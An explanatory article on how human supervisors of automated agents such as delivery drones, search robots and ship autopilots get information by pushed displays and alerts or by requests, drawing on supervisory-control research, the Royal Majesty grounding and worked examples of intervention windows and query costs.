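# Push and pull access to an automated agent's reasoning, and whether people can intervene in time

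## How a supervisor learns what an automated agent is doing

A person who supervises an automated agent, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car or a program that writes software, can learn about it through push or pull access. With push access, information reaches the supervisor without a request, on a screen that is always on or in a message from the agent. With pull access, the supervisor has to ask for it with a question, a click or a command. Designers have to choose between the two for each piece of information, and their choice affects how soon a supervisor understands that something has gone wrong and how much time remains to stop it.

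*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes the supervisor's work, called supervisory control, as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. In larger systems, the supervisor works in a cycle of planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring how it carries out the instructions, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result.

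### A drone pilot's two monitors

Pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company, never use a joystick. Blanks explained in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that each pilot oversees many flights at once from an office. The software plans and flies every route, and the drones send back no camera picture. The pilots monitor the missions, the weather, other air traffic and system health, and they respond to alerts.

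In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) simulated this job for trained Wing pilots. The left monitor showed the drones in flight, with a line of coded airport weather in the top corner. The right monitor showed the positions that crewed aircraft broadcast, with a chat channel beside them. A pilot who wanted to know more about an aircraft clicked on it or hovered over it. If the weather turned bad, the pilot was supposed to pause operations. In the busiest version, the researchers aimed for 80 to 100 drones in the air at once over an area of 37 by 20 miles.

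Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* describes remote pilots who can override a drone's flight path when another aircraft enters the airspace. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 driverless cars (Waymo, 2026). US regulators are still settling the drone pilot's role. The proposed rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight would create a "flight coordinator" who oversees individual flights, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

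Nobody can follow every event in a system of this size. Sheridan and Hennessy added that a supervisor who had all the relevant facts might still be unable to take them in and weigh them. They wanted the system to supply only the information a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form, and to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. This is difficult because somebody has to decide in advance what information that will be.

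### State and reasoning

The supervisor needs to know the agent's state and reasoning. The state is what the agent is doing now, including its mode, goal, plan, progress and limits. The reasoning consists of the facts, constraints and trade-offs behind the agent's choice.

A supervisor who can see what an agent is doing, but not why, can misjudge it. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, had people follow a search robot through a damaged building in a computer game, with a map of the planned route in front of them. Suppose the robot passes two rooms on the route and heads for a third. The person watching can see the change of plan but cannot tell whether it is a fault. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the person asks about the deviation, and the robot answers that the team has already searched the rooms it skipped. Without that answer, a supervisor might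 send the robot back unnecessarily, or get used to skipped rooms and miss a real fault.

A progress figure has the same weakness. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of an agent that measures its progress by dividing the steps taken by the steps in its current plan. An agent at step three of four is at 75 percent. If that step fails and the agent switches to another plan, it may be at step two of five, or 40 percent. A supervisor who sees only the percentage knows that progress has dropped, but not that an action failed or which one.

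An agent's reasons are of little use to a supervisor who doesn't also know its state. For example, a pilot who learns that a drone has landed because its engine failed still needs to know where the drone is.

In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues distinguish transparency, which means that information is available for inspection, from explanation, which gives someone reasons. They point out that available information may be neither meaningful nor usable to the person inspecting it. A complete log of an agent's deliberations is transparent in their sense, but a pilot with a minute to act will get little from it.

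### Three routes

Chiou and colleagues use the terms push and pull for messages in their search task. The robot pushes information when it writes, without being asked, that room 205 is next. Its human partner pulls information by asking how many victims are in room 207. Chiou and colleagues class answers to "why" questions separately, as explanations, but a reason the robot gave unprompted would count as pushed information. The terms can cover all reasons as well as status, with volunteered explanations counted as push and requested ones as pull.

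Push comes in two forms that place quite different demands on a supervisor. A continuous display stays visible and changes as the agent works, like the map of drones on the Wing pilot's left monitor. An agent-initiated message arrives when the agent, or a rule in its software, triggers it. Archibald and colleagues support both in one agent. It makes the status of each task (pending, active, success or failure) available, and a designer can put this on a screen. It also has if-then rules, one of which makes a drone that has landed after an engine failure send its coordinates to a human teammate.

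With requests added, a supervisor has three routes to the agent, and each can carry state or reasoning. For a drone with a failed engine they might look like this:

| Route | Agent state | Agent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | The drone's symbol on the map turns to "parked" | A line beside the symbol reads "engine fault" |
| Agent-initiated message | An alert gives the drone's coordinates | The alert adds that the drone landed because its engine failed |
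| Request | The pilot clicks on the drone to see where it is | The pilot asks why it landed |

In the published example, the drone sends only its position. The cause, an engine malfunction, stays in the agent's stored beliefs, so a teammate who wanted to know it would have to find out some other way.

### Who starts, when, and how much

A "proactive" agent can be one that reports without being asked, reports early or reports a lot. These are separate choices, and an experiment that changes them together cannot show which one made the difference.

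Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, in *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, programmed simulated robots to patrol a spaceship in which power tubes keep breaking down. The reactive robots look for damage but report it only when their human partner asks. The active robots report it without being asked. The proactive robots do that too, then ask whether to repair the worst tube and remind the person of unfinished jobs. The main difference between the reactive and active robots is who starts the exchange. The proactive robots also start the exchange, but they add an offer of help and a reminder, so any benefit over the active robots might come from the offer rather than the information.

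An agent that always initiates communication may do so before or after it acts. The search robot announces that room 205 is next before it enters, while there is time to object. It reports "all clear" after the search, when the person can only note the result or send the robot back. Requests can also come before or after an action. A supervisor may ask for a plan before approving it, or ask about a detour that has already happened. The spaceship robots also follow a rule to avoid repeating reports too soon. In the researchers' example, a robot that finds a tube 15 seconds after its partner was told about it does not report it, but one that finds it after 35 seconds does.

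Agents can vary in how much they report. The spaceship robots give the number of damaged tubes in an area and name the worst, but they could list every tube or add why each one matters. Researchers similarly grade displays by content, in schemes called levels of agent transparency. The amount of detail doesn't depend on who starts the exchange, since an alert can be a page long and the answer to a question can be one word.

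### Looking has a price too

A supervisor does not have to ask for information that is on a continuous display, but somebody still has to look at the display, find the right spot and understand what it shows.

In one version of the simulation, the researchers introduced dangerous wind by changing 16012KT to 17022KT in the weather line on the Wing pilots' monitor. In aviation code, this means that a wind from 160 degrees at 12 knots has become one from 170 degrees at 22 knots. Apart from the time stamp, the rest of the line stayed the same. The pilots knew roughly when to expect a new report, and the new wind reading was on the monitor as soon as it changed. To use it, they had to turn from the traffic display, read a row of letters and digits, and recall which wind speed called for a pause.

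Holding the mouse over an aircraft to see its details is pull, because nothing appears until the pilot acts, yet it may take less effort than reading the weather line. Routes to information therefore differ in how much effort they take, as well as in whether they are push or pull. A glance at the middle of the screen takes very little effort. Looking at the other monitor takes more, followed in increasing order by a click, a search through a menu, and a typed question with a wait for the answer. The query cost of a request is the time and effort it takes and the attention it draws from other tasks, and designers can estimate it step by step.

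Requesting information differs in kind from seeing it on a display or receiving an alert, even when requests are easy to make. A supervisor makes a request only after thinking of something to ask. The supervisor may notice a change on a display by chance, and an alert can arrive while they are thinking about something else.

### The time in which a person can still act

All of this uses up part of the intervention window, the time between the start of a fault and the last moment when a person can still prevent the harm.

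Edgar and colleagues' spaceship has a clear example of such a window, though they do not use the term. Once a tube starts to malfunction, the team has 90 seconds to repair it before it fails permanently. The person's window is shorter, because someone has to walk to the tube and switch it off, and a robot has to get there and repair it. If this took 30 seconds, the person would have to start within 60. In general, if a fault begins at time *s*, the damage becomes permanent at time *d*, and the remedy takes *r* seconds, the window lasts *d* − *s* − *r*.

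The time available to intervene starts running when the fault occurs, not when the supervisor is alerted. The spaceship robots discover a failing tube only when their patrol reaches it, so some of that time has passed before even the robot that reports most can report anything. Switching the tube off is a partial remedy that slows its decay. A supervisor who knows that a tube is failing, but not yet why or how badly, can therefore have it switched off to gain time to find out.

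### Situation awareness

Researchers usually use the concept of situation awareness to assess whether a supervisor has taken in information. It has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For a search robot, Chiou and colleagues define the levels as perceiving its location, surroundings and status, understanding what these mean, and foreseeing how the robot will behave in the near future. Information about the agent's state directly supports perception, while its reasoning matters more for comprehension and projection, since a supervisor who knows why a robot turned left is more likely to guess where it will turn next.

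Researchers can measure situation awareness by asking people questions while they work. Adams and colleagues did this three times in every ten-minute stretch. Two minutes in, they tested understanding by asking which nearby aircraft the pilot thought was the most erratic. Later they tested projection with questions such as "Do you expect to change the system status in the next three minutes?" They did not test perception, the first level of situation awareness. The scores should be read with some caution because the right answer to the projection questions was nearly always "no", so a pilot who answered "no" out of habit would have scored well. Also, when no crewed aircraft posed a threat, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as a correct answer to the question about erratic ones.

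Other researchers infer awareness from what people produce. Chiou and colleagues counted the blocked passages and new openings that each participant marked correctly on a paper map, and divided by the total number in the building. This method doesn't interrupt participants, but it mostly captures what they noticed and wrote down. A participant could mark the map perfectly without knowing what the robot was about to do. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though both are called situation awareness.

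### Workload

Workload is the mental demand that a task makes on a person. Both push and pull access can add to it, because supervisors have to read and sort pushed messages and compose requests. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version, people also judge which of the six mattered most, and those judgments weight the total, but many researchers leave out the weighting. Chiou and colleagues added up the six ratings, each on a five-point scale, so their scores can't be compared directly with scores from the full version.

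Some teams take physical measurements instead. Edgar and colleagues recorded changes in pupil size. Adams and colleagues fed heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity into a formula that gives a score from 0 to 100. They treat scores of 60 or above as overload and scores below 20 as underload, meaning the job demands too little of the pilot.

The timing of researchers' questions matters as much as their content. Chiou and colleagues gave the questionnaire after each 20-minute mission, so a frantic half minute in the middle got no separate score. Adams and colleagues asked for ratings three and six minutes into each ten-minute stretch, which is closer to the events being rated but gives the pilot another task. In their computer model of the job, answering the researchers' questions was the main source of predicted load on speech and hearing.

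## Noticing that something is wrong before asking about it

A supervisor has no reason to ask for an explanation until something looks wrong, such as a robot skipping a room, and the time left to intervene shrinks in the meantime. If the supervisor has 60 seconds, as in the spaceship example, and takes 50 to suspect a fault, only 10 remain to ask, read the answer and decide what to do.

A supervisor can ask an agent the same questions every hour without suspecting that anything is wrong. This catches a fault only if one of the questions would reveal it, so somebody has to have thought of the fault beforehand. To catch any other fault, the supervisor has to be looking in the right place, see the sign of trouble and recognize it as one.

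### Where a supervisor looks

In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders treated monitoring as a sampling problem. People can't watch every instrument at once, so they look at each one from time to time and infer what it did in between. Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering, which holds that a signal whose highest frequency is *W* cycles per second has to be sampled at least 2*W* times a second to be reconstructed. For example, a pointer that swings back and forth once every ten seconds has a *W* of 0.1, so an observer needs to look at it at least every five seconds. Someone who looked every ten seconds would find it in the same place each time and might conclude that it wasn't moving.

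*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the idea. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They glanced at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44*W* times a second, reasonably close to the predicted 2*W*. The fit was much worse with six dials, two of them very slow. Five other students glanced at each of these about 0.18 + 0.61*W* times a second, which gives 0.47 for the fastest dial (*W* = 0.48), half of what the theorem requires, and 0.20 for the slowest (*W* = 0.03), more than three times the requirement. Across all six dials, the theorem requires 2.4 glances a second, and the students managed about 1.8.

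Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker and got nearly the same line. Their students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. The rate was 31 percent for the slowest dial and at least 47 percent for each of the others, even though the students looked at the slowest dial more often than the theorem requires. The theorem is about reconstructing a whole movement, which is a different task from catching a single event as it happens.

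Supervisors of automated agents mostly have to catch single events. If an agent works for months and then fails once, its supervisor has no pattern of failures from which to learn when to check. How often the supervisor must check depends instead on the intervention window. If the window is 60 seconds and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to understand what is wrong, they must check at least every 50 seconds for as long as the agent runs, and nearly every check will find nothing.

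In practice, people don't look on a fixed schedule. In the 2018 experiment, students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast-moving pointers also drew their eyes. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether these patterns depended on seeing movement from the corner of the eye. In varying order, 33 students watched the dials normally and through a window that followed their gaze and hid all the other dials. With the window, the share of crossings they caught fell from 46.8 to 31.1 percent, and they hardly favored the fast dials any more. Much of what had looked like learned expectation was a response to visible motion. Expectation might matter more after long practice, since these students watched for minutes and the participants in Senders's experiments watched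 for many hours.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these influences in a model called SEEV, after its four factors: salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move to see it), expectancy (how often the person expects something to change there) and value (how much it matters). In its simple additive form, the attention that an area attracts is

*P(A)* = *sS* − *efEF* + *exEX* + *vV*

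where the capital letters are the four factors and the small letters are the weights given to them. Effort has a minus sign because people avoid looking at things that are hard to reach. The result is a relative score, which can be turned into a share of attention by dividing it by the total for all areas.

This example uses the Wing drone pilots' monitors, with invented ratings. It assumes that every weight is 1 and each factor runs from 0 to 3.

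| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic display | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Coded weather line | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weather line that flashes in high wind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In this example, dangerous wind matters as much as a nearby aircraft, but the plain weather line gets only 2/11 (18 percent) of the pilot's attention. If the line flashes when the wind passes the limit, its share rises to 5/14 (36 percent). The designer could also move the line closer to the traffic. The dial experiments support moving it, because students matched their glances to the speed of the dials much better when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen than when they were at the edges.

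### When the mode changes

An automated system's mode attracts little attention on almost all of these counts. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves and what a given command means. It typically appears as a short label that may stay the same for hours.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. Dialing in 33 meant a descent at 3.3 degrees in one mode and at 3,300 feet per minute in the other, which is about four times as fast at a normal approach speed. A pilot who was wrong about the mode could enter the intended number and get a dangerous descent.

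Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline cockpits in the 1990s and found that pilots had particular trouble keeping track of modes that changed without their command, for instance when the aircraft reached a target altitude. A crew might learn of the change only when the aircraft did something they hadn't expected and couldn't explain, which Sarter and Woods called an automation surprise. Surprise prompts people to ask questions, but by then the mode has already affected the flight.

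Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues as evidence that people can look directly at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. In that study, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator that included several awkward automation events. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and examined how well the pilots understood the automation.

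The pilots watched basic flight information far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed by itself. Sometimes they read a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers blamed this partly on displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly on gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complicated modes. A more prominent label would help with the display problem, but a pilot who doesn't know what a mode does would still have no reason to be alarmed by it.

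Mumaw and Billman add that people can be aware of things they haven't looked at directly. Eye tracking can therefore make supervisors seem either more or less aware than they are.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening, it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the navigation error to the cable of the ship's GPS antenna.

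The cable came loose from its connector about 52 minutes into the voyage. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions, so it no longer corrected for the drift. On the officers' electronic map, the ship's symbol stayed on the planned route while the ship moved steadily away from it.

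The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, and from then on its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. This was push access in both its forms, a message followed by a continuous display. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably couldn't hear the chirp, and nothing changed on the console. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the company that built the autopilot had expected a GPS failure to show up in other ways and hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

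The officers still had plenty of chances to see the two labels. The master (the captain) required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from the GPS receiver. If they kept to that schedule, they read the screen about thirty times while it was showing "DR" and "SOL". They all knew what the labels meant and had seen them before, but they all testified that they hadn't seen them on this voyage. They were reading the screen for the coordinates, which looked normal.

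They also had a loud alarm for bad position data, which went off when the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the receiver was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed instruments, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. On earlier voyages, brief losses of GPS had usually set it off, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had come to rely on this backup instead of checking the receiver. They took its silence as a sign that the GPS was working.

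The crew also had clues from outside the ship. Early in the evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye. After dark, the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

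Throughout the evening, the master asked about the buoys to check the ship's progress. He asked the chief officer repeatedly about the first buoy and learned that the ship had passed it. He twice asked the second officer about the next one, and the second officer said he had seen it, although he hadn't. The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed the buoy. The answers the master received depended on the same faulty positions as the map, and no one asked whether the GPS was still receiving satellites.

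The ship had a second, independent receiver that would have exposed the error. It used a land-based radio system called Loran-C, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. and found their positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then, and the NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The depth alarm didn't help either, because someone had left it at the harbor setting of zero. At its usual setting of three meters, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

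### Complacency and its critics

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Researchers often call such overreliance "complacency", meaning people monitor an automated system less closely than they should because it usually works.

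*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains complacency as a matter of attention. It appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't get rid of it. On this account, complacency needn't involve laziness, because a person with too much to watch takes attention away from whatever has needed it least, usually the automation.

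Neville Moray argued that supervisors should be called complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would. Even someone who samples perfectly will miss some events, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that the word names a failure without explaining how it happened. An investigator can infer complacency from an accident and then use complacency to explain the same accident.

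The Royal Majesty case partly supports both objections. The GPS had been reliable for more than three years, so an ideal observer wouldn't have needed to check its mode often. But the officers did look at the receiver often enough, and looking at the coordinates more often wouldn't have helped them. It also isn't clear that they were overloaded. The weather was fine, and the autopilot's manual warned that a navigator with a faultless system might lose interest in watching it. The word "complacency" leaves out much of what happened, including the misplaced receiver, the alarm that compared one dead-reckoning position with another, and the hourly check that used the same source as the map.

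### What the grounding implies for push and pull

Pull access would have helped these officers little, however quickly the system answered, because they did not suspect a problem. The continuous display made matters worse by showing a convincing picture of a ship on course, which the second officer trusted over the lookouts' reports. The NTSB wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". Pushed information can thus suppress the doubts that would lead someone to ask a question.

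Push access failed too, but mostly for reasons a designer could fix. The chirp was too short and too far away, and the labels were small and in another room. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer hadn't connected. The NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone turns them off, and systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. It also concluded that critical information about the equipment's status should be visible from the main console.

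Comparing receivers can reveal that one is wrong even when it shows no sign of a fault, whereas a better label helps only if the receiver detects its own failure. Similarly, a routine request, such as an hourly question, protects a supervisor only if the answer comes from somewhere other than the display that raised no concern.

### Acting on a suspicion too early

The Royal Majesty's officers needed to become suspicious sooner, but that doesn't mean every supervisor should step in at the first sign of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in AI or robotics, and five were experienced. They watched the map the robot was building, its planned path, its camera pictures and its status. When they thought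 it was in difficulty, they could give it a new point to head for.

The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. Each run allowed one intervention, which ended the run. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered after the intervention. They measured the timing of interventions relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at a planned failure point for ten seconds.

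Novices stepped in earlier than either of the other groups. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people often gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. Novices therefore didn't necessarily notice problems earlier, since an experienced supervisor could have seen the same stall at the same moment and decided to wait.

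Intervening earlier did not lead to better results in this experiment. The robot did not cover significantly more area with the novices' help than with no help (*p* = 0.13), but it did better with help from the intermediate and experienced groups. Timing may not have been the reason, because the novices also gave worse directions. In one tunnel, they sent the robot into a narrow passage it couldn't easily handle. Each run also allowed only one intervention, so a person who used it early could do nothing about later problems. An experiment could separate the effects of timing and direction by having novices choose the moment while experts choose the direction, and vice versa.

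The study also had only five experienced participants, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Waiting did little harm in this task. A robot that sits against a wall for another 20 seconds loses some exploring time, whereas a ship heading for a shoal may lose its last chance to turn. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to recover and how much time is left to intervene.

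Confidence was a poor indicator of who needed help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions on a ten-point scale, the novices averaged 7.0, the experienced group 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. With pull access, a novice who feels sure that the robot is stuck has little reason to ask whether it is already working its way out.

Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. The robot would then have to notice problems instead of the person, but this would work only for problems it can detect. In one of the four tunnels, the planned failure was a bad choice of route. At a junction late in the run, the robot took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, new one. It kept moving normally, so a robot that asked for help only when it got stuck would not have asked there. Only a few people noticed the mistake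 and corrected it.

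## What a request costs in seconds and attention

A supervisor who has noticed something odd still has to find out what it means. Chiou and colleagues break a request for information into five steps: deciding what information is needed, forming the request, making it, watching for the reply, and processing the reply. Receiving pushed information takes two steps, watching for it and processing it. When the search robot skips a room, a person who has to ask must realize that they need a reason and not, say, a location, put the question into words the robot can handle, type it, watch the chat window, and read the answer. If the robot writes "skipping 201, already searched" as it passes the door, the person only has to see the message and read it.

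A button marked "Why?" can reduce typing, and faster software can shorten the wait, but neither helps a person who hasn't worked out what they need to know. Waiting also divides the person's attention, because they may lose sight of the robot while watching the chat window or miss the reply while watching the robot.

Counting steps can understate the time push takes, because a person goes through the five steps of a request only when they want something, but goes through the two steps of push for every message. If a request takes 13 seconds and a pushed message takes 4, push saves time only if the person would have asked about at least three in ten of the things the agent reports. Chiou and colleagues compare a request with receiving the right information at the right time, but they warn that a robot that always explains itself could leave its partner filtering a stream of messages, or make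 the partner too passive to ask when they should.

Messages can also hold a person's attention when something else needs it more. Cummings, a researcher at MIT, used a chat window to question people while they controlled simulated Tomahawk missiles. Some fixated on the chat instead of their main task, controlling the missiles. These people were answering questions, but a supervisor who asks a question in a chat window could be distracted in the same way while waiting for the reply.

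### Six vehicles and a 40-second window

An invented example shows how much a few seconds can matter. One operator supervises six automated vehicles by looking at each in turn, and a full round takes 30 seconds. A fault can start at any point in the round, so the operator is equally likely to take anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds to look at the faulty vehicle. The operator recognizes the fault on sight, and the intervention window is 40 seconds.

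| Step after detection | Explanation on request | Continuous display |
|---|---|---|
| Form the question | 2 s | – |
| Wait for the answer | 3 s | – |
| Read | 8 s | 4 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| Act | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total response | 22 s | 13 s |
| Latest detection that leaves enough time | 18 s | 27 s |
| Interventions in time | 60% | 90% |

An operator who has to ask needs 22 seconds after detection, so they must detect the fault within 18 seconds of its start. That happens in 18/30 of cases, or 60 percent. With the display, they can detect it as late as 27 seconds after it starts, which covers 27/30 of cases, or 90 percent. In general, if the window is *W*, the response takes *R* and a round takes *C*, the share of interventions in time is

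(*W* − *R*) / *C*

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Each extra second of response costs 3.3 percentage points here, so the display's nine-second advantage is worth 30 points. It is worth that much for any window between 22 and 43 seconds. If the window is 13 seconds or less, neither route works, and if it is 52 seconds or more, both always do.

The calculation also assumes that every fault shows in how the vehicle moves. If only half do, the operator has no reason to ask about the rest, and the request route's share falls to 30 percent. The display's share stays at 90 percent if the display also reveals the hidden faults, such as a vehicle driving smoothly toward the wrong address. But the operator would then have to read something about every vehicle on every round. If that added two seconds per vehicle, a round would take 42 seconds and the display's share would drop to 27/42, or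 64 percent.

Now suppose there is no such display, but the agent announces 70 percent of faults as soon as they start, and the operator deals with all of those in time. The operator still relies on requests for the other 30 percent of faults and catches 30 percent of those faults. This adds 9 percentage points, for a total of 79 percent.

The total share of faults caught depends on which ones the agent can detect. Of 100 faults, 50 are visible to the operator and 50 are hidden. If the agent announces all the visible faults and 20 of the hidden ones, the operator never suspects the other 30, so the total is 70 percent. If it announces all the hidden faults and 20 of the visible ones, the operator catches 18 of the other 30 by asking, so the total is 88 percent. Announcements are therefore most useful for faults that the operator cannot see.

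Giving the operator three vehicles instead of six would also save time. A round would take 15 seconds, and an operator who had to ask would still be in time for every visible fault. Alternatively, an operator with six vehicles could stop any that looked odd and ask afterward. Deciding and acting take nine seconds, so even a fault detected at the end of a round would leave a second to spare. However, the stop would be needless whenever the vehicle had a good reason for what it was doing.

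### When a question is worth its cost

An operator who asked about every vehicle on every round would find some of the hidden faults but have little time for anything else. Decision theorists handle this kind of choice by estimating the value of information, which is how much better a person's decision is likely to be with the information than without it. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, used this idea to calculate how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. The procedure uses preposterior analysis. Before looking, the supervisor works out the best response to each thing they might see, then averages the payoffs, weighted by how likely each observation is.

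For a single question to an agent, a simpler rule will do. The supervisor should ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that something is wrong, *L* is the loss that the answer would allow them to avoid, and *c* is the query cost.

In the vehicle example, forming the question, waiting for the answer and reading it take 13 seconds. Suppose each second away from the other vehicles loses 0.1 units, so a request loses 1.3, and the avoidable loss from a fault is 100. If a vehicle looks normal and the probability of a fault is 0.01, asking saves 1 unit on average, which is less than the 1.3 lost, so the operator is right not to ask. If the vehicle then brakes for no visible reason and the probability rises to 0.05, asking saves 5 units on average, so the operator should ask.

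A four-second glance at a display uses only 0.4 units, so it is worthwhile in both situations. A glance breaks even when the probability of a fault is 0.4 percent, and a request breaks even at 1.3 percent. Between those figures, a sensible operator will look but not ask, and will miss any fault that only an answer would reveal. Supervisors who rarely ask questions may therefore be using their time well, and training them to ask more could make them worse at the job overall.

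The avoidable loss also shrinks as the window closes. Once a fault is more than 18 seconds old, the operator in the example can't ask about it and still act in time. Asking then has no value, however likely the fault is, and the operator should stop the vehicle instead.

The rule also assumes that the answer will reveal the fault. If the answer reveals it only with probability *q*, the expected saving is *p* × *q* × *L*. On the Royal Majesty, *q* was close to zero for the master's questions about the buoys, because the answers were based on the same faulty positions as the map. With *q* at 0.3, even a four-second glance at a normal-looking vehicle would take more time than it saved on average.

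### Small costs change how often people look

People respond to delays as short as a second, but not always to their benefit. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see each show's start time, end time, day and channel in a window below the recorder. Another group had to move the mouse and click a gray box to uncover each item. A third group memorized the details beforehand.

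The researchers estimated that students took about half a second to glance at the window, 1 to 1.5 seconds to click, and half a second to a second to recall a half-learned detail. Relying on a shaky memory was therefore usually quicker than clicking, but no quicker than glancing.

The students who had to click uncovered an average of 1.3 items for each show they programmed correctly. They hardly ever checked a setting after entering it. In a second experiment, Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight students who had the details in plain view. These students looked at the details 4.3 times as often as those who had to click. The ratio is rough, because it compares eye movements in one experiment with mouse clicks in another, and some of the glances may have had no purpose.

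Students had to keep programming each show until they got it right twice in a row, so skipping the check and guessing wrong took far more time than clicking. The students who had memorized the details needed the fewest attempts. Those who had to click did somewhat worse than those with the details in view, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that harder access changes how often people look than that it leads to more errors.

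Gray and Fu's explanation is that people choose the quickest method at each moment, without deliberating, even if it leaves them worse off in the long run. Gray, Sims and colleagues later argued in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* that people divide a task between looking and remembering according to the time each takes. The rival view is that people will make extra physical effort to spare their memory.

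If supervisors behave like these students, the six-vehicle example understates the drawbacks of requests. It includes the seconds that a request takes but not the requests that an operator skips to save those seconds. Relying on memory is also riskier for a supervisor, because an agent may have changed its goal since the supervisor last asked, whereas a television channel stays the same while a student programs the recorder.

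### How long people spend on an answer

The example allows eight seconds for reading an answer and five for deciding what to do, but people often take less time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds. In 45 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

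If the operator in the example took 5.9 seconds to read and decide instead of 13, requests would be in time for 84 percent of visible faults, close to the display's 90 percent. But the participants saved time partly by not reading. Spillner and colleagues hid in one of the explanations an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 percent of those who saw it did not follow it, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check.

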